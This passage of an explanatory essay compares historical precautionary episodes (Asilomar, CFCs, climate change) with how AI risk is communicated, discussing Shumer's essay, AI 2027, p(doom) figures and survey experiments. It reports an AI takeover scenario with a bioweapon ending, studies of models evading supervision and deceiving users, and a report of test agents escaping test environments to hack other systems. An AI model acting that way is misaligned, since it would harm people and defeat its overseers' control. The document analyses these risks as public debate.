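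About 140 people, most of them biologists, held that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its funding.

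Residents near the laboratories had not been at Asilomar. When Harvard University planned a new laboratory for this work, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which scientists argued on both sides. The city council asked for a three-month pause, which it later extended, and appointed a board of citizens from outside the field to study the question. The board recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council made the recommendations law in February 1977. The board members did not need to settle whether an epidemic was likely, because the precautions imposed so little burden that they were worth taking in any case.

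The feared harms did not appear. Government researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into gut bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules at the end of the 1970s. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm was a mistake. Berg did not, but he wrote in 2008 that scientists had since done countless such experiments without a reported incident.

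The preparedness paradox is less of a problem here than with the year-2000 computer bug. If the precautions had prevented an epidemic, accidents should have become more common as the rules loosened and experiments multiplied. They did not, so the original fear was probably exaggerated. Still, the pause delayed two kinds of experiment by seven months, which was a small loss when nobody knew how dangerous they were.

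People who want a pause in AI cite this precedent most often, and the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017. But in 1974 a few hundred scientists could stop the work by agreeing among themselves, and most of them depended on the same public funders. They competed for prizes more than for profits, since Genentech, the first large genetic engineering company, was not founded until 1976. When the institute asked AI companies for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company agreed.

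### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), a paper from an environmental advocacy institute, dates the first warnings to the early 1970s, when Paul Crutzen and others worried about nitrogen from human activities. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland identified another threat, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in most spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards for years without breaking down. High in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

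Before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, some manufacturers changed their propellants, and the federal government banned CFCs in most aerosols. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates this ban to 1977, several years before most of Europe did anything similar. CFCs had no easy replacement in refrigerators and air conditioners, which went on using them.

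The warning then began to look exaggerated. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. By 1984 it had reduced the estimate to between 2% and 4%. A year later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third each spring. No model had predicted this, because the models left out chemical reactions on ice clouds in the polar winter. They were right that CFCs destroy ozone but badly wrong about where and how fast the damage would occur.

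In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production by half. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so no country could gain much by refusing to join. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole influenced the agreement. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators relied on global models and never discussed Antarctica because scientists had not yet explained the hole. Even so, the delegates probably did not ignore it entirely. Two weeks after the signing, scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible for the hole, and governments later turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

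The global response to Molina and Rowland's warning took thirteen years, which is fast only in comparison with other environmental treaties, though *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) calls it an "immediate global response". Mégie (2006), in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, stresses the delay between the early 1970s, when the issue emerged, and the international rules of the mid-1980s. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement". The Antarctic ozone hole still opens every spring, and scientists don't expect it to recover until about the 2060s.

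### Climate change

Scientists had good evidence about climate change for longer than they had about ozone. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet, and Charles Keeling began measuring its steady rise in 1958. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers described the danger in a public report in 1965. In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C, most likely by about 3°C, which is still the best estimate. According to the foreword of the panel's report, a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

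On 23 June 1988, during a hot and very dry American summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. His testimony made front pages, and within four years most of the world's governments had signed a climate convention. But the convention did not require any country to cut its emissions by a fixed amount. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Global emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1988.

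Governments had promised much the same caution about climate as about ozone. The European Environment Agency quotes the Montreal Protocol's reference to "precautionary measures" and the climate convention's statement that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective action. But governments had to ask much more of people on climate, because replacing coal, oil and gas affected nearly everything people made, heated or drove, while replacing CFCs affected a few products. Companies that sold fossil fuels also had strong reasons to dispute the science, and some spent heavily on doing so.

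### How often early warnings prove right

We can't learn from four famous cases how often early warnings are worth heeding. The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, has made the largest attempt to learn from such cases. For its 2001 report, it asked specialists to write histories of 14 hazards, including asbestos, CFCs and mad cow disease. Each specialist had to say when the first credible warning came, what governments did about it, and what losses resulted from their action or inaction.

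Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured workers. The British government did not decide to ban the last common type of asbestos until a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes many other cases, including lead in petrol and mercury poisoning in Japan. It concludes that in the historical cases of harm to health, there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

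However, the agency chose its cases with hindsight. The 2001 report acknowledges that it took them from "well-known hazards" whose effects people now understood, and that all of them were *false negatives*, dangers that governments wrongly treated as harmless. Suppose 100 warnings rest on equally weak evidence and 14 of them prove right. A book about those 14 would show that waiting was a mistake every time, even though a government that acted on all 100 would have been wrong 86 times. Acting on all of them might still have been worthwhile if unnecessary precautions did little harm, but we could not judge that from the book. Many of the report's contributors had also taken part in the events they described. Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on CFCs.

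The agency knew about this gap. It had invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution for the first report, but found none of the suggestions suitable. For the second, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was not real. Only four met this test:

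- the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- limits on using radiation to kill germs in food
- extra maize planting in 1971 to make up for a crop disease that did much less damage than expected

About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms were classed as real risks, and another third as unsettled. Critics had included the ozone hole and global warming among the false alarms in books published in the mid-1990s. This should make people slower to declare a warning false.

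But four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be wrong, because the 88 were cases that somebody had already accused of being false alarms. They are no more representative than the agency's 14 hazards. The definition also excludes the 11 alarms on which no regulator acted. One was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which rested at first on a study of 12 children. Large studies found no link, but the scare reduced vaccination in Britain. Hansen and Tickner did not count the scare because health agencies had gone on recommending the vaccine, but for anyone deciding whether to warn the public, it was a harmful false alarm.

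Other critics objected to how the cases were sorted. The count first appeared in a journal article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that the article labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. A comment published by Cambridge Network called the confidence test a subjective judgement. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but think their main finding would still hold.

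They also argue that regulators can catch needless rules quickly, but two of their four examples suggest otherwise. The United States withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s. Saccharin carried a warning label from 1977 to 2000.

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a fairer sample of 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971. He took them from a list that another researcher had compiled in the 1970s, when the outcomes of many were still unknown. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the resulting book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. This is far from four in 88, although a list of controversies leaves out warnings that nobody argued about.

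Mazur also found that warnings were more likely to be valid if the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if it came from officials or campaigners. Hype made no difference. By this standard, a laboratory's finding that an AI model deceives its users deserves more initial trust than a campaign group's forecast of extinction. But the rule is only a rough guide. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about pesticides in 1962, wrote as a journalist and citizen rather than as a researcher at an institution.

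### Conditions for early action, and whether AI meets them

People often cite four conditions to explain why governments acted early on ozone. Scientists could measure how the harm occurred, few companies made the chemicals responsible, substitutes were available, and the public had a clear image of the problem. The other three cases suggest which of these conditions matter most.

| | Atomic weapons | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer | Climate change |
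|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable mechanism | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Yes |
| Few producers | Yes | Fairly few | Yes | No |
| Available substitutes | No | Yes, safer bacteria | Yes for spray cans, later for other uses | Few in 1988 |
| Clear public image | Only after Hiroshima | No | Yes | Weak |
| Years from public warning to binding rules | 1 (US), 18 (treaty) | 2 (US) | 3 (US), 13 (treaty) | 32 (treaty) |

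The availability of substitutes fits the pattern best, since people acted soonest where they could keep most of what they wanted and give up only the dangerous way of getting it. This is a reasonable guess rather than a finding, because there are only four cases and at least four possible causes.

Deodorant makers could replace CFCs with another propellant or sell roll-ons instead. AI has partial substitutes of this kind. A specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins can help find medicines without being able to run a company or write its own successor, and the ban proposed in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* would not cover such systems. But AI companies are trying to build systems that can do almost any work, and investors value them for that generality. Le Menestrel and Rode's *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* reviewed cases from both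 of the agency's reports and found that continuing looked profitable to the industry in virtually all of them. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported a treaty only in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. No AI company has a replacement product that would earn more if governments banned superintelligence.

The most advanced AI has few producers, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. Franck and colleagues proposed controlling atomic weapons by rationing uranium ore or by accounting for every pound mined. Proposals to track large stocks of computing power follow the same logic, but they would be harder to carry out because chips have many ordinary uses and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, which is impossible with uranium. The atomic case also shows that having few producers is not enough to ensure control. Only one country made atomic weapons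 for the first four years, and only two did for the next three, but no authority stood above them and neither trusted the other. If the United States and China see AI as a contest for military power, controlling it will be more like controlling atomic weapons than controlling the chemicals in spray cans.

Some harms from AI have a more measurable mechanism than others. Statisticians can count lost jobs, even if they argue about the cause. Loss of control is much harder to measure. Researchers can test whether a model evades supervision in an experiment, but nobody can use the result to calculate the chance of a catastrophe the way Charney's panel calculated warming from carbon dioxide. METR's time horizons measure what AI can do, not what damage it will cause. Better measurements would help people judge the warnings, but climate change shows that governments can have good measurements for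 decades and still delay action.

The American ban on CFC aerosols came eight years before anyone had heard of the hole over Antarctica, which satellite pictures later made a vivid and famous image of ozone loss. At the time of the ban, the only public image was a spray can in the bathroom. It may have worked well because it connected a remote danger to something people could stop buying. The best-known image of dangerous AI is still the robot from *The Terminator*, which suggests machines with bodies and guns and doesn't show viewers anything they can do about the danger.

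AI also differs from all four cases in ways that these conditions do not cover. CFCs did not change between 1974 and 1987, so regulators who took thirteen years were still dealing with the substance in the original warning. An AI law that took as long would apply to systems its drafters had never seen. AI could also bring much larger benefits than CFCs did, so needless restrictions could do more harm. But the historical record is biased against warnings of human extinction, because historians can study only the dangers that people survived, and no list of past warnings could include one about extinction that proved correct.

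## How the size of the change has been explained

People who warn about transformative AI have to describe something nobody has seen. Some compare it with a familiar event, while others tell a story about the next few years, give a probability of disaster, or ask people to try the latest AI models themselves. In each case, people have to draw a conclusion about the future that they can't yet check.

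### A comparison with February 2020

Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published "Something Big Is Happening" on the social network X in February 2026. In a shorter version for *Fortune*, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, the world had changed. He thought AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

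Shumer's main evidence was his own job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave for four hours, and return to find that the AI had written, tested and corrected it. He expected lawyers, accountants and nearly everyone else who works at a screen to have the same experience, probably within one to five years. He argued that displaced workers could not simply retrain, because AI would be improving at their new jobs too. The longer original, *Something Big Is Happening* (Shumer, 2026), also cited METR's time horizons and argued that AI was already helping to build its successors.

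The essay had more than 20 million views within a day and 65 million after two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later figure of more than 80 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read all 5,000 words must be far lower. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thought the essay was good mainly because ordinary readers could digest it and discuss it at dinner, unlike a recent essay by Amodei.

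The comparison to Covid persuades because nearly every adult remembers early 2020 and how wrong the calm people were. It also lets writers preempt the objection that their warning sounds exaggerated, because the early Covid warnings did too. But mistaken warnings also sound exaggerated. People who took swine flu seriously in 1976 felt they had noticed something others were missing, and no pandemic came.

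Whether the comparison fits depends on how the pandemic unfolded. Health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. Scientists published the virus's genome in the second week of January, China closed off Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. On 25 February, an American health official told the public to prepare for possibly severe disruption to daily life. Italy locked down nationwide on 9 March, and by the end of the month most Americans were under stay-at-home orders. The US unemployment rate rose from 3.5% in February to nearly 15% in April.

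AI has changed daily life much more slowly than Covid did. Covid infections doubled every few days in many places, and governments suddenly closed schools and shops. Ten months after Shumer's essay, AI has had no large effect on employment. Shumer did expect the disruption to take time to "ripple through the economy", but a reader who remembered only the comparison with Covid would have expected it by March.

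People's exposure to AI is also less uniform than their exposure to the virus. Almost nobody was immune to the virus, although it was far more dangerous to the old. AI has changed programming first, and a lawyer can't test a contract by running it, as a programmer can with code. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, liability rules and slow-moving organisations. Shumer conceded some of this when he advised readers to move towards work that requires somebody to take legal responsibility.

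In February 2020, anyone could read the coronavirus genome and the death counts, and a city of 11 million people was already locked down. In the *Fortune* version of his essay, Shumer relied mostly on his own experience, a conversation with the managing partner of a law firm, and predictions by the heads of AI companies. This shorter version left out the best public evidence for rapid progress, which came from METR. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false, but thought Shumer had taken true facts out of context.

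The pandemic also gave individuals something useful to do, since staying at home protected them and others. Shumer advised readers to pay $20 a month for a good AI model, use it on real work for an hour a day, and build up savings. He wrote that the biggest advantage was "simply being early", and that it would disappear once everyone caught up. His advice may help one accountant keep a job that another loses, but it can't protect accountants in general. It also fits badly with his claim that AI will improve at whatever people retrain for.

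Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agreed that AI was improving quickly but called Shumer's essay irresponsible. Both work with the Abundance Institute, which wants few restrictions on AI. They argued that opening with a pandemic is bound to frighten people, who will then try to wait out the change instead of using the new tools. Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone. Chilson and Frazier are right that a virus is a poor comparison for something with large benefits.

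They also accused Shumer of contradicting himself by complaining that a few hundred researchers were shaping the future and then explaining that anyone could build an app with a few sentences. But both can be true, because a person who builds an app with an AI model has no say over which model the model's developer trains next.

Pavón had "no doubt" that Shumer had used AI to write the essay. If so, tens of millions of people saw a small demonstration of what he was describing. But Shumer had presented the essay as the honest version of what he tells friends and family, and some readers would trust it less if they knew that AI had helped write it.

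### A story told month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the next few years, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly. He and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would follow from each, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result to make it more engaging.

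In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. China steals one of its models in early 2027, and by the end of that year AI systems have taken over the research and become superintelligent. When employees find signs that the AI is working against them, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company doesn't slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses briefly, adopts a safer design and builds AI that does what people want.

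*AI 2027* makes its ending believable by having each month follow plausibly from the one before. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. The authors also learned from writing the story when they tried to find a happy ending in which making AI safe required a long slowdown, but couldn't make the international politics realistic.

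However, each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, has about an 11% chance of coming true. Yet people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The forecasters who read about an invasion gave a probability about three times as high, although relations could have broken down for many other reasons.

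Lifland knew about this trade-off. He recalled that the authors had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI has in the story. But he pointed out that a story without surprises can be just as misleading. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that nothing strange will happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is slightly better than even. One far-fetched episode is therefore not a good reason to reject the broad forecast, since AI could take over AI research without any theft by China. Episodes that fit together well are not a good reason to accept it either.

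The scenario reached many more people than its authors expected. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described it as a "detailed fictional scenario", and *On different worldviews* mentions reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, had read it. Bengio recommended it while noting that nobody can see the future. The authors wanted people to argue with their scenario in detail, so they offered prizes for alternatives, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

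The details about people and governments have been the least reliable. Kokotajlo wrote a similar forecast in 2021, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) called "eerily accurate" about the technology but wrong about the effects on society, as Kokotajlo conceded. *AI 2027* has had similar problems. When Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead checked it against events in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), they thought the passage on automated coding had held up very well. Its largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. It also predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by then, and they saw no sign that it had.

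### A date in the title

The title of AI 2027 referred to the single year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of superhuman AI. Many readers took it to mean that they expected superhuman AI in 2027. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still expect to wait until 2030. In November 2025 the authors added a note to explain this.

Their dates have since moved later and then earlier again. The table shows Kokotajlo's medians, the dates by which he thought each milestone had a 50% chance of arriving. Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

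| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same for programmers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human researchers | End of 2028 |
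| November 2026 | The same for researchers | During 2027 |

News reports added to the confusion. The project's website showed results based on Lifland's assumptions, which led to later dates, and journalists attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected the error that January. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to 70% to 90%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average mattered less than how much AI was speeding up its own development, an effect that Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves estimated was then only 17% as large as they had predicted.

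They then changed their dates again because of that quantity. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which the story does not reach until five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening so soon at less than 4%. They now expect AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down, and they called for an industry-wide pause.

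The new date depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were from 1.3 to three times its past rate. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, its effect would be a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. The forecasters wrote their update in a hurry and could not settle why their model had been wrong. They were right to change their minds when the evidence changed, but people who hear 2027, then 2030, then 2027 again may decide that they are guessing.

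### One person's probability

Many researchers summarise their worry as a single number, their personal probability of catastrophe, known in the field as *p(doom)*. A researcher who gives 20% thinks a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing a black ball from a bag of 100 balls, 20 of them black. Because the number expresses a belief, two well-informed people can give very different numbers without either having miscalculated.

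A numerical estimate of the risk fits in a headline and lets people compare AI with risks they already refuse to take. In a 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign for safer technology, asked their audience to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance that everyone on it would die. Hardly anyone would board such a plane, and the comparison is fair about the size of the risk. But aircraft engineers would base their estimate on test results and decades of crash records, and AI researchers have no comparable evidence.

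People can also misunderstand what a p(doom) figure refers to. Lifland thinks an AI with the wrong goals would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone after taking control, because keeping people alive would use few of its resources. Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance that AI will take control, and a 40% chance that it will kill everyone if it does. That researcher's p(doom) is 40% if "doom" means losing control and 16% if it means extinction. A colleague who gives a 16% chance of losing control is much less worried, but the two might appear to agree if a newspaper reported only that each had a p(doom) of 16%.

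Many estimates also assume that nobody intervenes. Marcus Williams's 70%, for example, was for a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A listener who misses that condition takes the figure as a forecast of what will happen whatever people do, and may conclude that there is no point in trying to prevent it, when the figure is a reason to try.

People misunderstand even familiar probabilities. In 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Forecasters mean that it rains on three in ten days like tomorrow, but New York was the only city where most people said so. Many of the others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. Other psychologists have found that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, so a researcher who settles on 50% after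 careful thought may sound as if they have no idea either.

A useful estimate needs a date, an exact event and a condition, such as a one-in-five chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2040 if governments do nothing. It also helps to know how good the speaker's other forecasts have been. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research institute, which is a good reason to think he is careful with probabilities. But he could learn from his mistakes on those questions, which nobody can do with forecasts of human extinction.

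### Trying the latest models

People who try AI themselves do not have to rely on stories or other people's figures. Shumer thought most people who dismissed AI were judging it by old or free versions, which he compared to judging smartphones by a flip phone. He advised them to choose the most capable model available and give it a real task, such as finding every clause in a contract that could hurt a client.

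He was right that anyone who had last tried a chatbot in 2023 would badly underrate the models of 2026. He exaggerated when he wrote that free versions were "over a year behind", because OpenAI had given free users limited access to GPT-5 six months earlier. But free users often got a weaker model by default, and a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe learns little about whether it could do an accountant's job.

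People who spend an afternoon with a good model see only what AI can do now. To conclude that it will soon transform the economy, they also need to know how fast it is improving and whether the task they tried is typical. Shumer tried to fill this gap with a rule of thumb, that whatever AI can "kind of" do today it will do nearly perfectly in six months. This is a forecast, which people can't confirm by trying the tool.

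What people learn from trying AI also depends on their expertise. Someone who can't program may be amazed by a working app and be unable to tell that it stores passwords unsafely. A specialist will notice such faults, but may give too much weight to the one difficult part of the job that AI still does badly.

Using AI does not necessarily make people more worried about it. Frequent users in the Annenberg survey were less pessimistic than people who had not used it recently. Perhaps hopeful people use AI more, or perhaps people find it less frightening after it has helped them with everyday tasks. A demonstration can show that AI is capable, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could control a much more capable successor.

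### The argument that AI is a normal technology

In April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, and expect it to transform the economy and society, but over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies, and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

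Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. The first is *invention*, when researchers develop a method such as the large language model. The second is *innovation*, when companies turn the method into useful products. People and firms then *adopt* the products, and *diffusion* follows as organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades because they had to learn on real roads.

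He also uses the example of electricity in factories. American manufacturers could buy electric power from the 1880s, but electric motors drove only about 5% of their machinery around 1900 and half by about 1920. At first many owners just replaced the central steam engine with one large motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the work, which required new buildings and habits. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, quotes figures from the essay that suggest AI was at a similarly early stage. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

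This account also relies on a comparison with electricity, which has weak points. Electricity needed wires, motors and new factories, whereas a new AI model reaches hundreds of millions of phones and computers within days. Unlike electricity, AI can also write instructions for its own installation. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, points out that calling AI "normal" is a rhetorical choice. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, because some readers took "normal" to mean unimportant or predictable. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, finds broken metaphors in both the fear of rogue machine minds and the promises of utopia, and thinks they lead the public to worry about the wrong things.

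The two camps disagree mainly about whether a company can make its AI far more powerful before the rest of society adapts. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI research inside one company, which does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a superintelligent AI might design a good drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether the drug is safe in people.

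They also argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which would leave society many chances to intervene. This part of the argument looks weaker now. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents they were still testing got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

In November 2025, members of both camps wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that alignment was unsolved, that nobody should give AI control of critical systems, and that companies should be open about what they are building. A person who can't decide between the two accounts can therefore still support quite a lot of policy.

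### What events up to late 2026 imply

Todd's review found that AI's abilities have grown faster than nearly all forecasters expected. This is strong evidence against the view that progress was about to stop, but Narayanan and Kapoor had not claimed that it was. On 10 November 2026, the day Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast back to 2027, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they expect abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that the speed of human and organisational change will hold back the effects.

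They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and have begun to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. This is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. An AI that writes code and runs experiments can make human researchers much faster even if it can't yet choose a good question and answer it alone. But the scenario in *AI 2027* requires AI to do the whole job, and the reviewers' verdict suggests AI could not do that in 2026.

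Evidence from the wider economy looks better for Narayanan and Kapoor. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) calls the adoption of generative AI the most normal imaginable, and even boring. However, *AI 2027* did not predict an economic upheaval by now either. In its scenario, by late 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others, junior programmers are struggling, and people still disagree about how important AI is. The present calm is strong evidence against a literal reading of Shumer's comparison with the pandemic, but it hardly helps to choose between the other two accounts.

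According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Programmers might say they already have something close to this, but without an agreed test, the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether it qualifies.

The forecast that AI will be able to replace human researchers in 2027 is easier to check, at least for people inside the AI companies. Most people would learn that it had come true only if a company chose to tell them or a government made it do so. If the forecast is wrong by a wide margin, *AI 2027* was wrong about its central claim. Even if the forecast comes true, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that hospitals, courts and factories will take decades to change.

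## What experiments on AI warnings have found

Tens of millions of people saw Shumer's essay, but nobody knows how many changed their minds. To measure a warning's effect on readers, researchers usually run a *survey experiment*, in which they randomly assign people to read different texts and compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups must come from the texts. In most experiments on AI, warnings made people somewhat more worried. They only sometimes changed which policies people supported, and there is hardly any evidence that they led people to act.

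### Headlines about extinction

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they distract people from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments in 2024. They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about harms AI does now or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between the groups' texts.

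The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not moving. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was only 0.31 points, too small to be statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

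The evidence on whether warnings about catastrophe distract people from present harms was mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did, a difference that just missed significance after the correction. The third experiment repeated the question and found no drop. It deserves more weight because it had 4,800 participants, each of whom rated every statement, whereas participants in the second experiment rated only one of each kind. Regardless of what they had read, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

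So extinction stories do not seem to make individuals forget about biased software, but they may still distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at once, but a regulator with money for ten new inspectors has to decide which problem they will work on.

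### Asking the same question twice

Some studies of AI warnings have no control group. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked 500 Americans and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. It then showed them a news article or video about the danger and asked again. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The study was one of the first to measure the effects of such warnings and is now mainly of historical interest. Some people probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find, and without a control group we can't tell how much that contributed to the rise.

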